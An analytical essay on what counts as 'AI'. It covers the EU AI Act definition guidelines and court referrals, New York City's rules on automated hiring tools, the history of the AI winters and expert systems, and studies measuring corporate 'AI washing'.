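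The exclusion for simple prediction covers every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system relies on machine learning. The examples are all plain averages, which suggests that the Commission meant to exclude only trivial forecasts. Read literally, though, the sentence also exempts a large neural network that predicts no better than a plain average would, so a firm could avoid the Act by showing that its product performs poorly.

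Lawyers who advise companies also found the guidelines confusing. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic behind the examples and judged that the guidelines had "replicated and magnified" the contradictions in Recital 12. But it expected the suggestion that regression could fall outside the Act to be welcome.

In *Komisja publikuje wytyczne dotyczące definicji systemu sztucznej inteligencji* (2025), the Polish edition of its February announcement, the European Commission promised to update the guidelines in the light of experience and new cases. Despite the criticism, it left the passages that the ICCL had quoted unchanged when it formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as their opening paragraphs state, and national regulators may read the Act differently.

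### What the courts have been asked

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of Article 3(1). Three requests from national courts mention the AI Act, but none is directly about that article.

The earliest case, C-806/24, began with an unpaid phone bill. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that the operator, Yettel Bulgaria, calculated fees automatically and therefore owed the explanation that Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk AI systems. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), treat "artificial intelligence" and "automated decisions" as the same thing.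 That assumption is doubtful, because software that multiplies minutes by a tariff looks like basic data processing. The Court could reject the customer's argument on that ground without saying much about harder cases.

The same Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it in December as manifestly inadmissible because it lacked sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). That order covers only the second request. Smith (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, May 2026) still treated the first request as pending, but judged that neither it nor the other Bulgarian case could yet succeed on Article 86.

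The other Bulgarian case, C-245/25, comes closer to the definition. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes a dispute between two insurers in which the court's expert used software that simulates a road accident from figures the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". To answer, the judges may have to decide whether producing a result automatically is enough to make software AI. A simulator that applies the laws of motion to a car's speed and weight would be a good test, since its equations were written by people rather than learned from data. But the Court could easily avoid the question, because the relevant high-risk category covers tools for judicial authorities, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority. EU Law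 Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending.

C-159/25 is the least likely of the three to help. A Warsaw court asked whether a judge assigned by the Justice Ministry's random case generator, whose source code is secret, belongs to an independent tribunal. The case involves the AI Act only through a recital about courts, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* notes that a random number generator "is not obviously an AI system". In a non-binding opinion to the Court on 19 March 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann proposed that random allocation is lawful if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and interference. According to EU Law Radar, the judgment is still awaited.

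Poland's Supreme Administrative Court has decided a case about AI without defining the term. On 28 January 2026, in I FSK 800/23, it held that an algorithm trading financial instruments for clients without human intervention provides a brokerage-type service and qualifies for the VAT exemption that human brokers receive. According to Legal 500's guide to Polish law, which reports the ruling, no Polish court has yet attempted a definition of AI. The judges looked at the economic substance of the service, so the tax outcome would presumably be the same for a neural network and a list of trading rules.

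The Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scoring in 2023, under data protection law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a probability and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. This did not depend on whether the formula was AI, so a company could not avoid the rule by calling its formula ordinary statistics.

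### When it pays to say "just statistics"

A law that applies only to AI gives sellers a reason to say their software isn't AI. A company selling software to recruiters may want to advertise it as "AI-powered" but describe it to the regulator as "a conventional statistical method". The two descriptions need not contradict each other, because a fitted regression is machine learning in Mitchell's sense but arguably not AI under the EU's guidelines. The Commission looks at a system's architecture and function, so the brochure's wording doesn't determine whether the law applies.

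The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so a firm selling lead-scoring software has little to gain from denying that it sells AI. The temptation to deny it is strongest for tools that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, where a wrong classification matters most.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law defines these tools to include those based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, so an employer cannot avoid the law by arguing that its tool is only statistics.

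New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then narrowed the definition in its April 2023 rules. A tool counts only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, or the weight each one receives, to improve accuracy. An earlier draft had also required training and test data or cross-validation, but the department dropped that condition, which widened the scope again. For hiring tools, the rule classifies some methods differently from the EU guidelines.

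| Method | OECD definition | EU guidelines | New York City rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two hand-written conditions | Probably not AI | Outside | Outside |
| Expert system with many linked rules | Arguably AI | Inside | Outside |
| Score with hand-picked weights | Probably not AI | Probably outside | Outside |
| Fitted logistic regression | AI | Disputed | Inside, if it counts for enough in the decision |

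An employer in New York therefore gains by saying that experts chose the weights, while a vendor wants to tell customers that the product "learns". The larger exemption depends on how the employer uses the tool. The law applies only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the department defines as deciding alone, outweighing every other criterion, or overruling other conclusions. If a score counts for 40 per cent of a hiring decision and an interview and a written test count for 30 per cent each, the law applies, but it does not if all three count equally.

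The audits use simple arithmetic. An auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it, since publishing the figure could invite a lawsuit.

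In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that most tools were fair or that employers with bad results did not publish them. The low number of reports is just as ambiguous, because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without one uses no such tool, has judged that its tool does not count, or is breaking the law.

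Lara Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), concluded that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition and that vendors and employers were left to interpret it in ways that failed applicants. The evidence therefore supports part of the theory. Companies fought over the definition, as one would expect if classification is worth money, but they mostly gained room to say that a person makes the decision. There is little direct evidence of employers arguing that their software is too simple to be AI.

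The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city department's enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about these hiring tools in two years, and had found one case of non-compliance in a review of 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also tested the city's helpline, and three quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

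## Did inflated promises cause the AI winters?

In the 1990s many researchers and companies avoided the AI label because the boom of the 1980s had ended badly. An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it fall sharply after unmet promises. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major ones, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The usual explanation is that researchers promised too much and their sponsors lost patience.

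### A name for a grant proposal

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one hard problem, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

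John McCarthy, the young Dartmouth mathematician behind the project, chose the name. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalled that he and Claude Shannon, another of the four, had recently been collecting papers on related subjects. Shannon insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers they received seemed pedestrian to McCarthy. He wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the summer project. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another of McCarthy's reasons. He wanted to avoid cybernetics, the existing study of control and communication in animals and machines, because he did not want to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. Haigh calls AI a brand that let researchers present even a small project as a step towards a grand goal.

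The foundation paid about half of what the four had asked for. Most of the visitors came for short periods, did no joint work and wrote no report. But the name "artificial intelligence" proved useful. McCarthy recalled that when he and Marvin Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, Wiesner responded with enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose Logic Theorist was one of the few working programs at the workshop, went on calling their research "complex information processing" for some years.

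Bold forecasts soon followed. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the best-known example. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would match the brain's ability to solve problems within ten years, and that they would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He expected more people to work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives.

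In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The story was based on a demonstration of a computer program that had learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the machine that Rosenblatt then designed, which connected a 400-pixel camera to 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. It had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it was subject to the limit that Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969.

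### Translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation is the clearest case of a research programme that expanded because of its promises and shrank when they weren't met. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that computers might handle important kinds of translation within five years, perhaps three. A book from the technical publisher O'Reilly lists newspaper coverage of the demonstration among the exaggerations that preceded AI winters.

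American agencies paid for translation research for another decade. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then sponsored a panel of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess its progress. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee judged machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. It found no shortage of translators and no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and it recommended funding linguistics and tools to help human translators.

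American funding for machine translation largely ended. Other AI research continued, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US military's research funder, generously supported the laboratories at MIT and Stanford. Dostert's forecast probably made the disappointment worse. More modest forecasts might have given the researchers more time, but they would not have made the translations cheaper.

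### The Lighthill report

In Britain the doubts extended to AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the subject. He spent two months reading and consulting. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI research into work on practical automation, such as reading handwriting, and work that used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Between them Lighthill placed a "bridge" category, building robots, for machines and programs that imitated a human skill in a toy setting, such as stacking blocks on a table or playing chess, without doing a useful job.

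Lighthill found respectable but disappointing results in automation and brain modelling. He thought the robot work had achieved so little that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field. He singled out the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in the number of possibilities with the size of a problem, as the general cause. A program that can take any of ten actions at each step has 10 million possible sequences of seven steps and 10 billion of ten, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time.

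Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. A British company had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and regulators certified it only after they were convinced that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He saw nothing from AI that competed with this. He observed that the AI programs that did succeed were those people had given a great deal of specialist knowledge, such as Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He regarded this reliance on human knowledge as a serious setback for the more extreme hopes of AI.

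Inflated promises were part of Lighthill's argument. He wrote that publicised predictions had gone further than most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed those researchers. Respected scientists had told him in letters that a general intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill thought it wise to compare such forecasts with the record of earlier ones.

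The report hit Donald Michie's department at Edinburgh hardest. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, but that the department was already in trouble. It wanted an expensive American computer, its staff competed for the machines it had, and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of its routine administration, had left in 1970. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another leading scientist there, sided with Lighthill. He regarded AI as a tool for understanding the mind, coined the term "cognitive science" for that kind of work, and left for Sussex in 1974.

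The independence of Lighthill's report is disputed. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar (2020), who worked from Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?*, is more cautious. Agar found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, but argues that his criticisms also reflected his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. In 1982 Lighthill told the council that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie on the sidelines. He was hardly a neutral judge of that, but the remark fits the view that the quarrel was partly about Michie and his department. Broken promises gave Lighthill some of his best arguments, but the council also had other reasons to want a critical report.

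### Was there a first winter?

Many popular histories treat the Lighthill report as the start of an international slump. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, puts the first AI winter in the 1970s and links it to a sense that research was not living up to its hype. Haigh thinks this winter never happened.

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the five worst years, it had 3,500. Membership grew by roughly 23 per cent a year over that period, compared with about 19 per cent a year between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978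 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, and that American authors published seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977.

These figures show that interest did not fall, but they are weaker evidence about funding. A student who joined SIGART counted as much as a professor with a large military contract, and some new members may never have applied for a grant. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so a bad decade at MIT or Stanford could easily have been remembered as a bad decade for AI. Yearly grant totals for many universities would be a better test than membership.

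Even where American funding did tighten, hype may not have been the reason. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam era, barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. The law applied to every field ARPA funded, so AI researchers would have lost some freedom even if they had kept every promise. On this evidence, the slump was severe in Britain and in American machine translation, but not general.

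### Rules sold as intelligence

Lighthill considered the dependence on human knowledge a setback, but it soon became a selling point. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had developed Dendral, argued that a program needed only a few hundred well-chosen rules to match the decisions of a skilled professional. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how this idea became an industry. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from MYCIN to create EMYCIN, a "shell" into which anyone could, in theory, load the rules of a different trade. The part of the shell that applied the rules was called an inference engine.

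Specialists called knowledge engineers wrote the rules. If the phone company had hired one in 1985, she would have interviewed its best retention manager, written candidate rules such as "if a new customer pays late twice, offer a discount", and tested them on old cases. When the program recommended a discount for a customer whose bank had made a mistake, she would have traced the rules behind the recommendation and asked the manager about it. He might have said that he ignored late payments caused by a bank, and she would have added the exception. They would have repeated this until the program's recommendations usually matched his. The knowledge engineer did all the learning, and the program changed only when she edited it.

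Investors preferred shells to finished systems. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991), an AI researcher who had founded his own company, wrote that venture capitalists wanted a firm to have a product it could sell 100,000 times, rather than build one custom program for one client. They also wanted to be able to point to the AI in the product, and sellers pointed to the inference engine. Schank thought this misleading, because inference engines were fairly simple programs that checked whether the rules led to any conclusions. The hard part was working out what the experts knew and how to represent it, and a shell left that to the buyer.

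The shells were new and came out of AI research, so this was not relabelling. But the label misled buyers about what they were paying for. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls that the standard demonstration by Teknowledge, the most heavily promoted vendor, used about forty rules to choose a wine to go with a meal. When he suggested something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources.

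The industry's best advertisement was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations, and each order needed the right parts in the right places, down to small fillers that the machine needed to work. XCON, which began with 480 rules, turned orders into complete configurations. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

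XCON was less tidy inside than the advertising suggested. Rule-based programs were supposed to pick the best rule to apply at each moment, so that people could add new rules without worrying about their order. An engineer who helped bring XCON into DEC remembered that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, which took hours to trace. The developers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, and they wrote some of the hardest parts as ordinary code. The engineer still thought the system quite useful. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at a generous $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. A smaller firm with a smaller problem could not have spread the cost in the same way.

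Other firms sold hardware. Most AI programs used Lisp, a programming language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, and two companies that grew out of MIT made expensive workstations with processors built to run Lisp. Peter Hart, who started an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to form every week.

Governments added to the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national programme to build a new kind of computer, included work on conversing with machines in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present it as a threat to American industry and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which revived AI research there a decade after the Lighthill report, and Europe responded with the ESPRIT research programme. In 1983 ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, began the Strategic Computing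 Initiative. Its officials promised Congress direct military uses and chose self-driving vehicles as one test. The plan rested on the assumption that existing methods for rules, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster.

### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott, a Yale professor (not the McDermott who designed XCON), chaired a panel on the future of the field at an AI conference in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. McDermott described a "deep unease" among established researchers that expectations were too high. In his worst case for the next five years, Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles do not work, Japan abandons the Fifth Generation, every start-up fails and large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names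 of their research projects to something else". He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it, or even a milder version, very likely.

Schank, also on the panel, worried most about large companies, which were setting up AI groups with people who, in many cases, had only read a book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups produced less than their managers expected, the managers would complain to senior officials, who would cut research. He also criticized the industry as a whole, recalling that a colleague had said "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" when he explained that his new educational software drew on ideas from AI but had no AI in it.

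John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He thought customers who found that a system made mistakes, or took longer to build than they had hoped, would learn what the technology could do and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of projects worked. This was a sensible argument, and his own project had worked, but when an audience member asked for other successes, he listed several systems and admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government money would probably increase.

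Drew McDermott's worst case proved more accurate than he expected. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. Investors stopped backing start-ups, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999. Haigh's claim that all of it had happened by 1989 is slightly overstated, because the Fifth Generation project continued into the 1990s and a few vendors survived. Aion outlasted better-known rivals, perhaps because it sold to companies with IBM mainframes, and Neuron Data eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company.

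### What happened to the names

The forecast that everyone would rename their work was right about expert systems. During the 1990s vendors sold the same basic idea, automating a process with human-written rules, as "business logic". Job-seekers also had a reason to drop the old label. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* reports that Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, recalled that no company would hire anyone who worked in the field.

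Neural network researchers, by contrast, had worked under other names well before the crash. In the 1950s and 1960s many of them identified with "pattern recognition" or "machine learning", often in engineering departments. By the 1980s the leading AI textbooks covered only programs that manipulated symbols by rules. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. When Geoffrey Hinton and others revived the approach after 1986, they had reason to avoid the AI label because sponsors distrusted it and the researchers who used it had shown little interest in their work. Even in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge invited machine-learning specialists to help run the main European AI conference, few wanted to.

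| Technique | In the 1980s | In the 1990s and 2000s | By the early 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules written by people | Expert systems, sold as AI | Business logic | Sometimes AI again |
| Neural networks | Pattern recognition or connectionism | Machine learning, then deep learning | AI |
| Statistical speech recognition | Not called AI at IBM, though ARPA had counted such work as AI in the 1970s | Speech recognition or dictation software | Often part of an "AI assistant" |

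The label came back after neural networks began to outperform other methods. In 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Hinton and two students, won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and investment in the field took off. At first most people still called it machine learning or deep learning. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Gartner's website jumped between 2016 and 2017, which suggests roughly when business customers switched to that term.

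In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the renaming of machine learning as artificial intelligence a remarkable reversal, because the computer industry usually gives new names to old ideas and this time gave an old name to new technology. He attributes the change to popular culture, since "machine learning" sounds technical but everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels. His explanation is plausible but hard to test. Researchers' ambitions probably mattered too, since the founders of the AI company DeepMind openly wanted to build general intelligence.

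The same rule engine could have been called an expert system in 1986, business logic in 1996 and AI in 2018 without any change in how it worked. Only the last change of name would count as relabelling ordinary software as AI.

### How much the hype explains

The late-1980s collapse had at least four causes, which affected different parts of the field: hype, the cost of upkeep, cheaper hardware and budget cuts.

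The shell vendors suffered mainly because their customers' systems were expensive to maintain. Customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire a different kind of expert to maintain it, and few could afford a team like DEC's. Rules written by people would have been expensive to maintain even without hype, but hype made the problem worse. It encouraged companies to think that any programmer could build these systems, and it set off a rush to hire AI specialists that drove up their wages.

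Hype helped to create the market for Lisp machines but did little to end it. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became good enough to run Lisp and cost less, and Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, went bankrupt. This would probably have happened even if expert systems had succeeded, since customers would still have preferred the cheaper computer.

The causes are harder to separate at DARPA. The Reagan administration was cutting budgets, and the agency's new leaders preferred other kinds of computing. But officials had also won the money by promising military machines that they did not deliver, although speech recognition made good progress. Promises had the most direct effect at DARPA because Congress had paid for specific results and could see that it had not received them.

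The history of databases suggests that hype alone does not bring down an industry. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold idea that many people doubted. University researchers and start-ups promoted them at about the same time as expert systems, and companies such as Oracle became enormous. Haigh makes a similar point about the 1960s, when researchers in computer graphics and other fields made forecasts that proved too optimistic, though later work met and surpassed them. Customers and sponsors seem to forgive exaggeration if the product eventually does something they need at a price they can pay. South Korea is also hard to reconcile with the hype explanation, because its AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American sponsors were pulling out.

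Hype therefore explains the size of the boom better than it explains the failure of the products. It also helps to explain why grants became harder to get for AI researchers in general, including those who had never worked on expert systems. Because they all worked under the name "AI", they had benefited from the enthusiasm for expert systems and were also blamed when customers stopped buying them.

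## How common is the gap between AI claims and AI use?

Once AI was back in fashion, start-ups and large companies had a reason to use the name. The most quoted estimate, from 2019, is that 40 per cent of Europe's AI start-ups use no AI, but most people who repeat it misunderstand it. Researchers have since compared what large companies tell investors about AI with the staff they employ and the uses they report. They find a gap, though it often doesn't mean the companies' claims are false.

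### The 40 per cent figure

For *The State of AI 2019*, the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures individually reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 EU countries. It found evidence of AI "material to a company's value proposition", meaning important to what the company offered its customers, at 1,580 of them, or 56 per cent, which MMC rounded up to 60. Barclays, which partnered on the report, announced in *New research from MMC Ventures* (2019) that 40 per cent of AI companies "demonstrate little evidence of AI". The press went further, with headlines such as Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*.

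The exact remainder is 1,250 companies, or 44 per cent, so the rounding made the start-ups look slightly better. The change of wording did them more harm, because a company that uses machine learning only to sort its support emails does use AI but would fail MMC's test, which requires AI to be central to what the company sells. David Kelnar, MMC's head of research, added to the confusion by telling Forbes that his team found "no mention of evidence of AI" in 40 per cent of cases, a stronger claim than the report's.

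Some of these companies had never called themselves AI companies, a point the finance website Finadium made in its headline *No, 40% of European startups are not lying about having "AI"*. Computing, citing Kelnar, reported that data websites such as Crunchbase and PitchBook had often applied the label. According to The Quint, Kelnar thought most of the start-ups knew about the label and didn't correct it. Leaving a useful mistake uncorrected is not very honest, but it is different from making the claim. MMC credits Crunchbase as a source for its charts, so its list of 2,830 probably inherited some of those labels.

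The Irish Times' *Many of Europe's artificial intelligence start-ups have no AI* reported that many of the start-ups without AI planned to develop machine learning later. Its example was Skyscape, a London company that analysed rooftops to find space for drone landings and urban farms. Skyscape was still gathering data and used no AI at the time. MMC's map of British AI companies includes a Skyscape under property. If it is the same company, MMC's reviewers included at least one start-up without AI.

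The reviewers could easily have counted too many companies as using AI, because they relied on public information and interviews with executives. A company whose website described a rulebook as AI would probably have passed. It is also unclear how strictly they defined AI. In its introduction, MMC describes rule-based programs as a basic form of AI and machine learning as the modern form, but it does not specify which sense applied in the sentence that gives the count. MMC had no obvious motive to make the sector look bad, since half the money it had invested in the previous two years had gone into AI companies.

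The 44 per cent could overstate or understate AI washing, because some of the 1,250 companies had claimed nothing and some of the 1,580 may have claimed too much. The review does show that in 2019 an "AI" tag in a start-up database was a poor guide to what the company did.

### Talk and hiring at American companies

Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, avoided the problem of borrowed labels by using companies' own words. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares what executives say about AI ("AI talk") with the AI staff their companies employ ("AI walk").

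Li took talk from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives present results to investors. Only the prepared remarks counted, because analysts' questions steer the rest of the call. For each year, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts picked the 100 terms closest to "AI". ChatGPT then answered a fixed set of questions about each passage that contained one of these terms. Li kept a passage only if the company was currently investing in AI, was not outsourcing the work and needed staff with AI skills. The score for a call is:

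talk = 100 × (sum of each term's uses × its similarity to "AI") / (total words)

Suppose a tyre maker's executives speak 5,000 words and say "machine learning" five times, and that the term's similarity to "AI" is 0.8. The score is 100 × (5 × 0.8) / 5,000 = 0.08. That would put the tyre maker in the top 5 per cent. At least three quarters of the scores are zero.

Walk comes from résumés compiled by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. It is the number of current jobs whose descriptions contain one of that year's AI terms, as a percentage of jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter. If 8 of the tyre maker's 2,000 described jobs mention such a term, its walk is 0.4, which is about average. Companies with more walk later applied for more AI patents, which was not true of companies with more talk, so walk seems to measure something real.

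The data run from the start of 2016 to mid-2024. Li left out the information and technology industries and companies with fewer than 100 employees in the data. About two thirds of the remaining 2,094 companies had never mentioned AI on a call, and Li excluded those too. That left 721 American companies and 20,135 "firm-quarters" (one company in one quarter).

Companies that talked more about AI employed more AI staff. But larger, older and richer companies tend to do more of both, so Li also compared each company with itself over time, to see whether its AI team grew in the two years after its executives talked about AI more than usual. On average it did not, at any of the eight quarterly intervals Li tested. The margins of error are narrow enough that even a large rise in talk (one standard deviation) could plausibly go with only about two extra AI staff per 10,000 employees in a given later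 quarter, against an average of about 39.

A noisy measure of talk could produce a result like this by hiding a real link. However, the same measure did show a link before 2019, when companies that talked more about AI went on to employ more AI staff. Li suggests that companies have since become readier to make empty claims because AI is fashionable, but AI also became easier to buy. Li excludes passages that mention outsourcing and counts only a company's own staff, so bought-in AI should be missing from both measures. But a statement such as "we are investing heavily in AI" passes the filter if the executive doesn't name a supplier. If the tyre maker then rents a model from a cloud provider, the data show its talk but not its use of AI.

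Measures of AI use based on résumés are meant to expose relabelling, but relabelling could inflate them, because employees follow fashion too. An analyst who has run regressions for ten years can change "statistics" to "machine learning" on a résumé, which raises the company's measured AI use.

In a January 2026 conference poster, Li counted 246 cases between early 2016 and mid-2022, mostly in manufacturing, in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. Li does not give the total number of cases in which companies talked about AI plans, so the percentage that went without hiring can't be calculated. Some of these companies may have hired their AI staff before the call, and manufacturers may be especially likely to buy AI built into machinery. The poster also defines talk as "forward-looking", while the earlier paper kept only statements about current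 investment, so their results may not describe quite the same thing.

Li left out technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. This is the study's main limitation for understanding relabelling, because it excludes most vendors of "AI-powered" software.

### A Chinese study and a rate that cannot be traced

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, ran a similar comparison on about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They also left out software and IT companies, along with financial firms.

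The talk score measures how often a company's reports and investor presentations use 142 AI terms, with less weight given to terms that appear everywhere. This is multiplied by one plus an "exaggeration" rating between 0 and 1. An AI model that reads both images and text assigns the rating. A chart with specific accuracy figures that match the text gets a rating near 0, and generic artwork beside grand claims gets one near 1. Two companies that mention AI equally often can therefore differ in score by up to a factor of two. On 500 documents, the ratings agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

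The investment index combines the share of a company's new patents that are for inventions rather than minor designs, the growth of its software and data assets relative to revenue, and the share of its pay that goes to technical staff. None of these measures is specific to AI. A drug company that employs many chemists and patents new molecules would score well without using any AI, while a retailer that rented an excellent AI model would score badly.

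The main result matches Li's. Companies that talk more about AI also invest more, but a company that starts to talk more does not go on to invest more. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. The same pattern appears in two countries and under two quite different sets of measures, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset. But both studies could be missing AI that companies buy from outside suppliers.

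Wen and Guo also classify 12.4 per cent of firm-quarters as AI washing. They count a company as washing if its AI talk is in the top 30 per cent of its industry for that quarter and its investment over the next year is in the bottom half. These cut-offs largely determine the rate. If talk and investment were unrelated, 30 per cent of 50 per cent, or 15 per cent, would meet both conditions by chance. The actual figure is a little lower because companies that talk more tend to invest more. If every company in China doubled its AI talk without investing more, the rate would not change, because the rankings would stay the same.

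Other researchers avoid cut-offs by subtracting a company's rank for AI investment from its rank for AI talk. A study presented at Rutgers Business School uses this method and allows for "AI hushing", in which a company understates its AI, perhaps to hide it from competitors. The method can show which companies exaggerate more than their peers, but not how common exaggeration is, because the ranks on both lists add up to the same total, so the average gap is always zero.

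Wen and Guo say their rate of 12.4 per cent is close to the rate of about 10.8 per cent that they attribute to Li. That figure is not in Li's July 2025 paper or on the poster, and neither sets a threshold that could produce it. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) repeats the figure and says Li measured action by research spending and patents, although Li used résumés. For Wang and Qiu's study of Chinese companies, one of Wen and Guo's papers gives a rate of about 30 per cent and the other gives 12 to 15 per cent. The higher rate is for exaggeration about digital technology in general, which may explain the difference. These discrepancies are a reason to check the original studies before using the rates.

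### What companies tell the regulator

A company can talk more about AI without claiming to use it. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) distinguishes talk about AI from claims to use it in reports filed with the SEC between 2017 and 2025. The reports came from 653 large American companies that were in the S&P 500 share index at some point in those years. A keyword search of about 33,000 filings found 26,279 passages on AI, each made up of a sentence and its neighbours.

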